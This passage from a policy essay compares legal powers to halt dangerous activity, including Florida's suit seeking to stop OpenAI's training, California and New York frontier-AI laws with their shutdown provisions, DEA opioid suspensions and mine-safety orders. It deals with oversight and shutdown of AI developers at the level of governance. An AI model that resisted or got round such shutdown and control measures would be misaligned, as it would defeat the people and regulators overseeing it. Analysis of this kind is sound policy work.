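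The attorney general would still have to show that he was likely to win. In an earlier case under the same statute, reproduced in Hall Approved's *Florida District Courts of Appeal, 2019*, a trial judge granted the attorney general an injunction and froze a company's assets based on affidavits and exhibits. The judge later dissolved the injunction because the attorney general hadn't pleaded actual damages, and the dispute went to appeal.

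The larger problem is that Florida's strongest claims don't support its most ambitious request, an order that OpenAI stop training new models. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT's safety, a judge can order it to stop misleading them, but that doesn't justify an order to stop training. The trade-practices statute covers advertising, offering and providing goods or services, and OpenAI isn't offering anyone a model that is still being trained. Florida could reply that its complaint lists designing a dangerous product without adequate safety testing as an unfair practice. That helps Florida, but the product described there is ChatGPT rather than a model in training.

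The nuisance claim fits better because courts can order someone to end a public nuisance before anybody gets hurt. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as safety. But courts disagree about how far the idea extends. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a drug company's marketing of opioids, partly because the company was selling a lawful product.

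The first order is also very broad. As WLRN describes it, the order covers "any" model, including small and harmless ones, and isn't limited to Florida. A judge in Highlands County may reasonably hesitate to control what a California company does on its own computers, particularly when the order doesn't specify who the independent approver would be. California has since created a possible source of approvers. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September the state enacted two laws that set up state systems for certifying AI evaluators and registering auditors.

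### How OpenAI answered

OpenAI replied publicly that it had already paused training its most capable models, on 25 September, and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. This weakens the case for urgency, but OpenAI alone decides when to end the pause, and a court order would require someone else to agree.

The company also said it wanted to work with states on rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*. The implied criticism of the remedy is fair. Uthmeier cited reports of tens of thousands of security incidents involving both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, yet his order would leave Anthropic free to continue.

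On the Florida State shooting, OpenAI said ChatGPT was a general-purpose tool and was not responsible for the crime.

### How fast the case has moved

| Date in 2026 | Days since filing | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 0 | Florida sued in state court |
| 13 July | 42 | The case was in federal court, and Florida had asked to return to state court |
| 10 September | 101 | A federal judge had sent the case back |
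| 28 September | 119 | Florida asked for the temporary injunction |
| 4 December | 186 | No ruling on the injunction appeared to be public |

More than half of this time went to deciding which court should hear the case. Florida said in its complaint that it was making no federal claims, but one of its claims relies on a federal children's privacy law. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reported on 13 July that the judge hadn't ruled on the state's request. Florida called OpenAI's arguments for federal court "frivolous" and an attempt at delay, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

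By 10 September the judge had agreed that the case belonged in state court. Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) that the federal court did not gain jurisdiction over state consumer claims merely because they rested on a breach of federal law.

The courts are responsible for only part of the 186 days, because Florida did not ask for urgent relief until day 119, though it could have done so on day 0. The 67 days from that motion to 4 December are a better measure of the courts' delay. In the worked example, where the model is probably harmless but might cause a $20 billion disaster, waiting 67 days has an expected cost of about $570 million, compared with about $450 million for a halt. By comparison, Commerce halted Fable 5 in an afternoon, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy about a day after the order there.

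A court-first law could avoid much of this delay. The AEGIS draft names one federal court for all halt requests, so the two sides wouldn't have to argue over which court should hear the case. A statute could also give the judge a deadline, which Florida's consumer law doesn't set for this kind of request.

The judge also protects OpenAI from an official with political reasons to act. Florida has campaigned against several technology companies at once. In one week in October, Uthmeier sought an order against Meta and sued Discord, a messaging company, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. He told the Highlands County court that OpenAI was "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man". He may believe that, but under an agency-first law, an official with the same views could have stopped OpenAI's training before anyone tested those views.

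*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight other state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state's courts. They allege, much as Florida first did, that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. These are probably the eight states that Mowshowitz described as trying to restrain OpenAI's testing.

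Separate lawsuits by different states make courts less likely to miss a dangerous model, because one unconvinced judge can't end the matter. They also make a wrongful halt more likely. If judges were willing to issue orders that applied nationwide, OpenAI would have to win in every state to keep training.

### California's vetoed halt power

California's legislature tried to give its attorney general a better legal basis for restraining developers than Uthmeier had. SB 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general would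 have needed a court injunction to stop a violation, but could have sought one on the basis of a risk that was not imminent.

SB 1047 separately required developers to be able to shut down their models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS, describes this "kill switch" as among the bill's most controversial provisions. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might switch off. Legislators addressed much of this objection by limiting the requirement to copies the developer controlled.

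Anthropic wanted the state to punish developers whose poor precautions led to a catastrophe, instead of policing the precautions beforehand. It argued that the science of AI safety was too young for officials to know which precautions worked. In August 2024 legislators adopted part of this approach. They reserved the largest penalties for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but kept the attorney general's power to seek an injunction. Anthropic then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI still opposed it, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that a state law could drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the bill mostly required safety testing the large developers had already promised.

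Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Both objections concern which models to cover, and neither is a reason to prevent an attorney general from taking the developer of a dangerous model to court. In the same message, Newsom wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

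### What the later state laws kept

Newsom commissioned an expert report, which recommended transparency and outside evaluation of models. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not ban releasing a dangerous model or provide for an injunction.

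California's attorney general might still be able to halt a model indirectly, through the state's general Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful business practices. Under SB 53, it is unlawful for a developer to break its own safety framework. If a developer had promised in its framework not to release a model without a particular safeguard, the attorney general could perhaps ask a judge to enforce the promise, and the case would be unusually easy to prove. But the developer writes the framework and can revise it, so a cautious company that promises more would be easier to halt than a careless one.

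New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that such fines might be imposed for minor technical violations and endanger smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, answered that it applied only to developers that spent enormous sums on training.

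Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The amended text drops the deployment ban and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul justified the changes as a way to build on California's framework and create a common benchmark for the leading technology states. The ban was dropped largely because California didn't have one, though companies that disliked it also had reason to favour a common standard. An earlier version also required outside audits, but after fierce opposition New York now asks developers only to disclose whether they use them.

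Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, has the same core of safety frameworks, risk assessments and published precautions, but it also requires developers to hire independent auditors. It has no shutdown requirement like the one in SB 1047. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed while those closer to the industry's existing practice became law, and attributes this partly to pressure from AI companies. The audit requirement may have passed because it leaves the decision to release a model with the developer.

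Illinois could therefore learn that a model was dangerous before anyone got hurt and still have to find a general law and ask a judge to stretch it to cover the case, as Florida did. Its attorney general would at least have an auditor's report instead of news stories and executives' remarks, though federal preemption could take away that advantage.

### Whether penalties can replace a halt

A penalty works best when it exceeds what a company gains by breaking the rule. By that measure, SB 53 is a reasonable way to enforce paperwork requirements. Publishing a framework or reporting an incident costs far less than the $1 million fine, so few companies will risk the fine to avoid the work. Regulators can also spot a missing document without waiting for a disaster.

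The $1 million fine is a tiny deterrent to releasing a dangerous model. The hypothetical developer would lose that much in less than four hours of a halt, and if its model caused the $20 billion disaster, the fine would equal 0.005% of the damage. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, so a developer that had spent $1 billion on that computing could have paid $100 million for a first violation. That is much larger, but still only 0.5% of the damage. A developer that follows a weak framework also does not violate SB 53, even if its model kills people.

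Victims can also sue for damages, which have no such cap, but the Florida State shooting shows how uncertain that route is. In October, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three private lawsuits, arguing that a chatbot isn't liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The families and survivors amended their claims, and OpenAI asked for dismissal again in late November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Nineteen months after the shooting, the two sides were still arguing over whether the law allowed the claims. Any award might be large, but a developer deciding whether to release a model next week will discount it heavily.

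Florida's old consumer law may worry developers more than the new AI laws do, because its $10,000 penalty can apply once for each user. But the law punishes misleading or unfair conduct, so it might not cover a developer who honestly warned everyone about a model that was still too dangerous to release.

Higher penalties would help with developers that are tempted to ignore a danger they know about, but would do less about developers that are sincerely wrong. OpenAI presumably thought its test environment was secure in July. A larger fine might have made it check more carefully, but it could still have been wrong. In that situation, an official or judge outside the company has to be able to look at the evidence and stop the model.

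## The 2016 law that raised the bar for suspending opioid distributors

Florida's attorney general had to stretch a consumer law to ask for a halt, but the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which polices controlled drugs, can itself stop a company from handling opioids before any hearing. In April 2016, during an epidemic of opioid overdoses, Congress raised the level of proof the agency needs to do this. The case matters for AI because the DEA's emergency halts can be counted before and after the change. They fell from 59 in fiscal 2011 to six in fiscal 2017, but they had already fallen to five in the last full year before the law, so something other than the law was limiting them.

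### How the DEA can suspend a company

Anyone who makes, distributes, prescribes or dispenses controlled drugs must register with the DEA. Distributors, the wholesalers that supply pharmacies, must also watch for and report suspicious orders, such as unusually large ones. The aim is to prevent diversion, in which legally made drugs end up on the illegal market.

To take away a registration, the DEA normally issues an order to show cause, which gives its reasons and starts a case before one of its administrative judges. The company can keep trading until the DEA's administrator makes the final decision. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) found that this decision came an average of nearly ten months after the judge's recommendation.

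If the danger is imminent, section 824(d) of title 21 of the U.S. Code lets the DEA suspend a company's registration immediately, at the start of the case. The suspension order has no expiry date and lasts until the case and any court review are over, unless the agency withdraws it or a court dissolves it. But the company can challenge the order in court the day it arrives. The power in the AI Kill Switch Act is similar in both respects.

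Before 2016 the DEA only had to find "an imminent danger to the public health or safety", and Congress had not defined the phrase.

### Two companies that fought their suspensions

On 2 February 2012 the DEA suspended a warehouse in Lakeland, Florida, owned by Cardinal Health, one of the country's largest drug distributors. Since 2008 the warehouse had sold more than 12.9 million doses of oxycodone, a strong opioid painkiller, to four pharmacies. One of them, a CVS store, received about 138,000 doses a month, while the other Florida pharmacies the warehouse supplied averaged about 5,300. A CVS pharmacist told investigators that many of her customers were "shady" and that some of the prescriptions she filled were probably not legitimate.

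Cardinal received the suspension order on 3 February and obtained a temporary restraining order against it the same day, at a hearing that no government lawyer attended. In *Cardinal Health, Inc. v. Holder* (2012), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the suspension order alone didn't contain enough for him to review, so he sent the case back to the DEA for its full record and a better explanation. On 29 February, after reading them, he refused to keep blocking the warehouse's suspension, which had been delayed by 26 days.

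Cardinal, not the DEA, had to satisfy the Winter test. It failed on irreparable harm, because the suspension of three of its warehouses in 2007 had cost it less than 1% of its current annual revenue of $102 billion. It also failed to show that it was likely to win. The judge asked only whether the administrator had a rational basis for thinking Lakeland was an imminent danger, and he was especially deferential because Congress had left the meaning of that phrase to her discretion. Cardinal objected that the DEA had searched the warehouse more than three months before suspending it, which suggested there was no emergency. The judge answered that he would not fault an agency for investigating before it took such a serious step.

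Court review exposed a mistake in the DEA's evidence. The agency had claimed that sales to the four pharmacies rose by about 803% from 2008 to 2009, but it had compared two months of 2008 with all of 2009. Exposing the error didn't help Cardinal, because sales had still risen steadily from 2009 to 2011, but it might have in a closer case.

Another company, KeySource Medical, had failed to block a suspension in 2011 in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio. But in Bates Drug Stores v. Holder (2011), a federal court in Washington State blocked the DEA's suspension of a Spokane pharmacy company. Pharmacy Times, apparently describing the same case, reports that the court found no administrative record behind the order and no sign of an imminent danger in the information the DEA had compiled. The court accepted lost revenue and profits as irreparable harm, which a small company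 can show much more easily than Cardinal could.

In March 2012 Bates agreed to pay $602,271 to settle claims that it had billed public health programmes twice for drugs that came back unused, according to the Justice Department's settlement announcement (2012). Even if Bates did this, double billing would justify recovering the money but wouldn't justify closing a pharmacy overnight.

These cases suggest the old test gave companies some protection. Judges deferred to the DEA once it had explained itself, but they were willing to stop an order when the agency had not documented its evidence.

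### The new definition and who wanted it

In the *Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2016*, Congress kept the words "imminent danger" and added a definition. To suspend a company at once, the DEA must now find all of the following:

- The company has failed to maintain effective controls against diversion, or has broken another duty of a registered company.
- Because of that failure, there is "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" of death, serious bodily harm or abuse of a controlled drug.
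- The harm will occur unless the DEA suspends the registration immediately.

The Inspector General calls this a higher standard of proof, though it mostly narrows the circumstances that allow a suspension. Part of the standard is easy to meet, because abuse of a drug counts as well as death, and a warehouse that ships millions of surplus pills will almost certainly contribute to some abuse. The "immediate" requirement is harder to meet. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act's definition of "imminent" arguably broadens the word.

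The 2016 law also let companies submit a corrective action plan after receiving an order to show cause. The DEA must consider the plan and decide whether to drop or postpone the case. This requirement does not apply to immediate suspension orders, so a company can't delay an emergency halt by promising to improve.

Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, introduced the bill in the Senate in February 2015, and Tom Marino, a Pennsylvania Republican, led the effort in the House. The distributors' trade association had spent several years lobbying for it, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Prescription-drug abuse legislation signed into law* (2016). The National Association of Chain Drug Stores also supported it. The Washington Post later reported that D. Linden Barber, a former DEA lawyer who had gone to work for the industry, helped write it.

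The industry's role is a good reason to be sceptical of the definition, but companies that had been suspended also knew what was wrong with the old law.

### The number of suspensions before and after the law

The Inspector General counted both kinds of order for each federal fiscal year, which starts in the previous October:

| Fiscal year | Immediate suspension orders | Orders to show cause |
|---|---|---|
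| 2008 | 24 | 50 |
| 2009 | 28 | 74 |
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

The Washington Post had reported slightly higher figures, 65 suspensions in fiscal 2011 and nine in fiscal 2014. Both counts fell by about 86% over those three years, before the law took effect in April 2016.

The law's effect after it passed is harder to determine. The DEA issued six suspensions in fiscal 2017, about the same as in 2014 and 2015. That was the only full year after the change that the table covers. But the numbers are so small that a drop of two or three suspensions a year would be hard to detect. The totals also combine doctors, pharmacies and distributors, so they could hide an effect on distributors alone. The Inspector General concluded that there was not yet enough data to judge the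 law's effect.

### Why the DEA had already stopped using the power

Part of the fall in suspensions came from the end of a campaign in Florida, where the DEA ran two large operations in 2011 and 2012. Florida accounted for 65 of the 142 suspensions in fiscal 2010 to 2012. Outside Florida, suspensions still fell by about two-thirds, from about 26 a year in that period to about eight a year over the next five years.

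The DEA also changed its strategy between 2011 and 2012, when its leaders decided to concentrate on distributors and pharmacies. A senior DEA lawyer told the Inspector General that these cases were more complicated than cases against doctors and took more resources. If this change explains much of the fall, the public may have lost less protection than the table suggests, because suspending one large warehouse can stop more pills than suspending dozens of doctors.

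Legal caution probably mattered as well. The DEA won the Cardinal case, but the same lawyer recalled that the judge thought the agency was "cutting corners" with its evidence. A manager who had worked on the case said suspensions began to "slow down" afterwards. The DEA issued 45 suspensions in the fiscal year of the ruling and 14 in the next, which is consistent with that account.

A case from California shows what that caution could lead to. In March 2015 investigators asked the DEA's lawyers for an emergency order against a doctor. They had pictures and text messages showing that he gave opioids to three young addicts in exchange for sex. The lawyers replied that the file lacked the prescriptions and the patients' records. Those are basic documents in a case about improper prescribing, so asking for them was reasonable. But a supervisor took the request as an attack on the case and went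 to federal prosecutors instead, and the DEA's lawyers say they heard nothing more for about 14 months. The doctor surrendered his registration in November 2016, 20 months after investigators first asked for the order, and later went to prison.

A former acting head of the DEA said relations between the investigators and the lawyers had historically been "toxic". Investigators became reluctant to propose suspensions at all. This problem was separate from the high legal bar, and Congress could not have fixed it by changing the definition of "imminent danger".

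The DEA gave the Inspector General some less worrying explanations for the drop in suspensions. Doctors were writing fewer opioid prescriptions, and the agency sometimes held off on a suspension to avoid interfering with a criminal investigation. Early in the period, more companies and doctors also gave up their registrations voluntarily, which stops them from handling drugs just as a suspension does.

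The Inspector General did not estimate how much each cause contributed. Legal caution and bad relations between the two offices seem to best explain the fall outside Florida, because they account for its timing and for why the number stayed low. Orders to show cause had recovered by 2015, so the DEA was still bringing cases, but it wasn't treating many of them as emergencies.

The DEA was also slow to cut its yearly limit on oxycodone production, which it could do without evidence against any particular company. It raised the limit from about 34,500 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013 and made no large cut until 2017. A lower standard of proof would not have helped much if the agency did not see the problem as urgent.

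The DEA also collected its evidence poorly. Its central database of suspicious orders contained reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. The rest sent theirs to local offices, and when the Inspector General asked for those reports, the DEA couldn't find them. Its main sales database could take a year to become complete. These gaps made every suspension harder to justify, and they became more serious once Congress required the DEA to show an immediate threat, because year-old sales data is weak evidence of one.

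Nobody knows how many people died because of missed suspensions. Opioids were involved in 47,600 US overdose deaths in 2017, but many of those deaths involved heroin or illegally made fentanyl, and suspending a legal distributor does not directly stop the supply of those drugs.

### Whether the law made suspensions nearly impossible

The strongest criticism of the 2016 law came from John Mulrooney, the DEA's chief administrative law judge, and Katherine Legel, a former law clerk at the agency. According to Marquette Law School, they argued in an article that if Congress had wanted to end immediate suspensions of distributors and manufacturers completely, it would be "difficult to conceive of a more effective vehicle" than the law.

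Their argument is easy to follow in the case of a distributor, because the distributor is several steps away from the harm. It sells pills to a pharmacy, the pharmacy fills a prescription, and a patient takes the pills or sells them. The DEA has to connect the distributor's poor controls to an immediate threat at the end of that chain and show that only an immediate suspension will prevent the harm. The distributor can weaken the case by dropping its worst customers once investigators appear. Cardinal had stopped supplying two of the four pharmacies before the DEA suspended its warehouse. An AI developer whose model helps strangers commit crimes is a similar distance from the harm, so the same wording in an AI law would be hard to satisfy.

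Robert Patterson, who succeeded Chuck Rosenberg as acting head of the DEA, was less worried. He told the Inspector General that the law's only challenge was that investigators had to give evidence to the agency's lawyers as soon as they received it. If a harm was already a year old when the lawyers heard about it, the agency would have to use an order to show cause instead of an immediate suspension. Sharing evidence that quickly seems manageable for a pharmacy that an investigator can visit in an afternoon, but less so for a distributor with thousands of customers.

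The sponsors replied that the old test was vague and that suspensions could cut patients off from needed medicine. They were right about the vagueness. The judge in the Cardinal case deferred so heavily to the DEA partly because Congress had given the agency no precise guidance. He also accepted that patients had an interest in getting their medicine on time, although he noted that other distributors and Cardinal's other warehouses could supply them. Hatch added that the DEA and the Justice Department had negotiated the final wording and had not tried to stop it.

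But Congress could have dealt with both complaints without requiring an immediate threat. It could have defined "imminent danger" more broadly and protected patients by setting an expiry date for suspensions or a firm deadline for a hearing. Cardinal's three warehouses were closed for roughly ten months after the 2007 suspensions. A time limit would have helped patients and companies in every case, while a stricter standard helps them only when it prevents the DEA from suspending a distributor, which it can do even when the danger is real.

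Court decisions since 2016 don't fully support either side. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia (2019) described the new test as "an even higher threshold". Fink, a professor of pharmacy law, describes what appears to be the same case, in which a judge dissolved the suspension of a pharmacy that dispensed drugs for treating opioid addiction. The DEA had noticed a suspicious pattern of prescriptions but had not identified any violation of the law, and the judge wanted more than "mere surmise". If the pharmacy was innocent, the suspension may have kept addicted people from their treatment, which is the kind of harm the law's sponsors described.

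In *Gulf Med Pharmacy, Inc. v. Dhillon et al* (2020), a court left a pharmacy's suspension in place, which shows that the DEA can still suspend pharmacies immediately. The ruling came ten weeks after the pharmacy had asked for relief, and an innocent pharmacy would have lost its controlled-drug sales for that time. The evidence on distributors is more favourable to Mulrooney. In May 2018 the DEA suspended Morris & Dickson, a distributor in Louisiana, but a judge temporarily blocked the order within days and the agency withdrew it.

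The government has also halted pharmacies by going to a judge first. Foley & Lardner's *Pharmacies* describes two temporary restraining orders that the Justice Department won in Tennessee in February 2019. The orders stopped pharmacies from dispensing controlled drugs at the start of the process for revoking their registrations. Going to court first can therefore be quick when the government has its evidence ready, and it means an independent judge makes the decision from the beginning.

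The definition was still in the U.S. Code, unchanged, in May 2026. A Senate bill, S. 1960, would have repealed two sections of the 2016 law, according to LegiList, but it never passed.

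## Imminent danger in mines and in other workplaces

Two agencies in the U.S. Labor Department have nearly the same standard for imminent danger but different powers to act on it. An inspector from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) can order miners out of a dangerous area at once. An inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which covers most other private workplaces, has to recommend that the Secretary of Labor ask a federal judge for an order.

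### Two definitions of imminent danger

Both laws cover a danger that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" before a specified event, but they differ on what that event is and on almost everything that follows. The table draws on the mine law in the U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining* and the workplace law in OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*.

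| | Mine Act, section 107(a) | Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 13 |
|---|---|---|
| The harm could come | "before such condition or practice can be abated" | "immediately or before the imminence of such danger can be eliminated through" ordinary enforcement |
| Who orders the halt | The inspector | A federal judge, at the Secretary's request |
| Limit on a halt without notice | None; it lasts until MSHA, a review commission or a court lifts it | Five days |
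| Pause while the company contests it | Not allowed | Up to the judge |
| Protection against a missed halt | Miners' representatives can contest the lifting of an order | Workers can sue to make the Secretary seek an order |

Neither definition sets a limit in hours or days. A mine inspector compares the time until an accident with the time needed to fix the problem. An OSHA inspector compares the time until an accident with the time ordinary enforcement would take. That can be long, because an employer that contests a citation in good faith does not have to fix the hazard until the dispute ends. Read literally, the workplace law therefore covers some dangers that develop too slowly to count as imminent under the mine law.

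Congress could borrow this idea for AI by calling a risk imminent if the harm might occur before the ordinary legal process could prevent it. If a lawsuit takes 90 days, a disaster that might happen on day 60 would qualify. This definition would give "imminent" a clearer meaning than it has in the FRONTIER Act or the AEGIS draft. It would still not cover an unlikely disaster such as the 2% blackout, which is hardly one that "could reasonably be expected".

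### What each inspector can do

A mine inspector who finds an imminent danger decides how far it extends and orders people out of that area. According to *Imminent Danger* (Eiter, Hrica and Willmer, 2018), the inspector can give the order orally and write it up afterwards. The written order must describe the danger in detail. People may not return until an MSHA official decides that the danger and its causes no longer exist.

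An OSHA inspector who finds the same danger must warn the workers and the employer and tell them that he is recommending court action. The warning may persuade the employer to fix the problem, and the workers at least learn what they face. If the Secretary seeks an injunction, the government should meet the usual test fairly easily when, for example, a trench is about to collapse on the people digging it.

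Both laws let people stay behind if the company needs them to remove the danger. The workplace law also lets a judge allow an orderly shutdown. The June order against Anthropic had no such exception for the company's foreign engineers.

The Mine Act has a slower procedure for a danger that is not yet imminent but that existing technology cannot fix. If the inspector also can't get reasonable assurance that continued mining will not lead to an imminent danger, he sends the Secretary a notice. The Secretary investigates, holds a public hearing if anyone requests one, and can then order people out. An AI law could use a similar procedure for a model that has a dangerous ability its developer doesn't know how to remove. The developer would get a hearing before any order, and the agency could act without claiming that a disaster was imminent.

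### How a mine operator contests an order

A mine operator has 30 days to contest an order before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC), which is independent of the Labor Department. The commission must promptly offer a hearing, and a federal appeals court can review its decision. The order stays in force in the meantime, because the Act bars the commission and the courts from granting temporary relief. The surface-mining law in Hodel, passed the same year, is more generous to operators because it lets them request temporary relief and requires an answer within five days.

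The inspector also gets considerable deference. In Old Ben Coal v. Interior Board of Mine Operations Appeals (1975), a case under an earlier mine-safety law, a federal appeals court held that an inspector's finding should stand unless there was evidence that he had abused his discretion.

But operators sometimes win. In FMSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Utah Power & Light Company* (1991), the commission vacated an order about poor visibility because the Secretary had not proved that the threat was impending. A serious hazard that might hurt someone eventually was not enough. The case was docketed in 1990 and decided on 31 October 1991, so the company waited at least ten months for the ruling.

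MSHA has also interpreted its power broadly. It once issued an imminent-danger order against the operator JJ&E for a general practice of poor safety, according to ISHN's *MSHA announces results of August impact inspections*. Its reasons included inadequate examinations of the mine and the number of citations and orders still outstanding from the past year. The definition of imminent danger does cover a "practice", but outstanding citations and orders are weak evidence that somebody is about to die. If the law had required MSHA to go to court first, a judge would have considered its interpretation before anyone had to leave the mine.

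The ban on temporary relief is easier to justify for a mine than for an AI model. A mine order usually covers one area and ends when the operator fixes a visible problem. An order against a frontier model could cut off millions of users for weeks while experts argued about whether the problem existed.

### The workers' right to sue over a missed halt

Most of the laws and bills in the earlier sections let a company challenge a halt but give the public no way to challenge a refusal to order one. But the workplace law lets a worker who might get hurt, or that worker's representative, ask a federal judge to compel the Secretary to seek an order if the Secretary "arbitrarily or capriciously" fails to do so.

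Suing OSHA for failing to act helps workers only if the court rules before the danger harms them. Farmstand's *Opening Brief* (2022), filed for workers on appeal, argues that they can sue whenever OSHA has arbitrarily failed to act, "without any other prerequisite". The brief also had to argue that the dispute was still live, or that such disputes end too soon for courts to review them. The appeal had a 2021 docket number and had only reached the opening brief in late January 2022, which is far too slow for a danger that might kill someone the same day.

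A similar right could still be useful in an AI law, because the danger from a model might last for months. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can ignore an evaluator's referral without giving a reason. If the evaluator or a state attorney general could ask a judge to review that refusal within a few days, the Secretary would at least have to explain it. But judges are reluctant to tell agencies how to use their resources, and it is hard for a challenger to prove that an official acted "arbitrarily or capriciously."

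### What the numbers can and cannot show

Eiter, Hrica and Willmer, researchers at a federal workplace safety institute, report that MSHA issued 1,821 imminent-danger orders at metal and nonmetal (non-coal) mines from 2010 to 2016, or about 260 a year. They read 797 of the orders and classed 516, or 65%, as simple cases in which a miner had skipped one necessary safety step. In one order, an inspector described a delivery driver walking near the edge of a shipping container, more than ten feet up, without fall protection. A halt like that might last only until the driver climbed down or put on a harness.

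The researchers also interviewed nine mine-safety professionals, who reported that miners had no systematic way to decide whether a hazard was an imminent danger. Under MSHA's guidance, identifying an imminent danger is a judgment "in light of all relevant circumstances". Inspectors can evidently apply that standard to a missing harness, but it would be much less useful to an official reading the results of an AI evaluation.

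Imminent-danger orders are only a small part of MSHA's power to clear a mine. During five months of surprise inspections, inspectors issued eight of them, compared with nearly 200 withdrawal orders for "unwarrantable failures" to follow the law, according to ISHN's *MSHA announces results of 5 months of impact inspections*. An unwarrantable failure is a violation that the operator knew about, or should have known about, and didn't fix. Inspectors therefore relied much more on proof that an operator had broken a rule than on a judgment that miners were in imminent danger.

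MSHA has published its imminent-danger orders since 2000, but the *107(a) Orders Data Set* excludes orders that were later vacated, so it can't be used to work out how often inspectors were wrong. Even a count that included vacated orders would miss some mistakes, because an operator has little reason to spend months contesting an order that lasted an hour.

The number of OSHA's court petitions would be just as hard to interpret. OSHA doesn't petition a court when an employer fixes a hazard after the inspector's warning, so a low number could mean that warnings work or that OSHA avoids court. A high rate of voluntary compliance would also be inconclusive, because it would cover only the dangers that inspectors saw.

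MSHA inspectors also spend much more time at the places they regulate than OSHA inspectors do. In 2025 they spent an average of 224 hours at each coal mine and 21 hours at each non-coal mine, according to MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance* (2026). OSHA covers millions of workplaces and can't visit most of them in a given year. If miners were safer than comparable workers elsewhere, the reason might be the inspections rather than the inspectors' power to act without a judge.

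Death counts are also hard to interpret. Deaths fell from 248 in 1978, the first year under the Mine Act, to 28 in 2025, but mining methods and the number of miners also changed. At metal and nonmetal mines, MSHA issued about 270 imminent-danger orders a year in 2013–2015, when deaths rose, and about 250 a year in the other four years that Eiter and colleagues covered. The difference is small, and it could mean that the mines became more dangerous or that inspectors became stricter.

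### Upper Big Branch and the powers MSHA had never used

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The Mine Safety and Health Administration already had two powers for dealing with mines that repeatedly broke safety rules, but it had never fully used either at any mine.

One was a sanction for a "pattern of violations". Once MSHA has notified a mine of a pattern, inspectors can order miners out of the affected area, without a judge's approval, each time they find another significant violation. Yet the first two mines to face the sanction's full effect did so only after the explosion, according to an MSHA announcement in the National Law Review. One of them received its notice a year later, in April 2011.

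The other power was to ask a federal court for an injunction. The Secretary can sue whenever she "believes" that a mine has a pattern of violations that she judges a continuing hazard. NPR's *Labor Dept. Asks Court To Close Massey Mine In Ky* reports that the government had not used this power for 33 years. MSHA inspectors could already close all or part of a mine, but mining resumed as soon as the operator fixed the immediate problem, and the same violations often came back.

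Ed Clair, formerly MSHA's top lawyer, told NPR that the agency had avoided court because its other methods seemed to work and mine deaths were declining until 2006. In court, officials would also have given up some control to the judge. Above all, they risked losing and setting a precedent that weakened their authority. The DEA became similarly cautious after the Cardinal Health case.

Nobody can know whether using either power would have saved the 29 miners. But MSHA's inaction is hard to blame on a high legal bar or the need for a judge. Fear of losing may explain why MSHA stayed out of court, but it doesn't explain why the agency went so long without using a sanction it could impose itself.

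### The suit against Freedom Energy

On 3 November 2010, seven months after the explosion, the Labor Department asked a federal court in Kentucky to close another Massey mine, Freedom Energy Mine No. 1, until the company made it safe. It was the government's first suit over a pattern of violations. According to an opinion on Leagle, an earlier Labor Secretary had asked a court to stop Meredith Mining from operating a mine, but apparently not over a pattern of violations.

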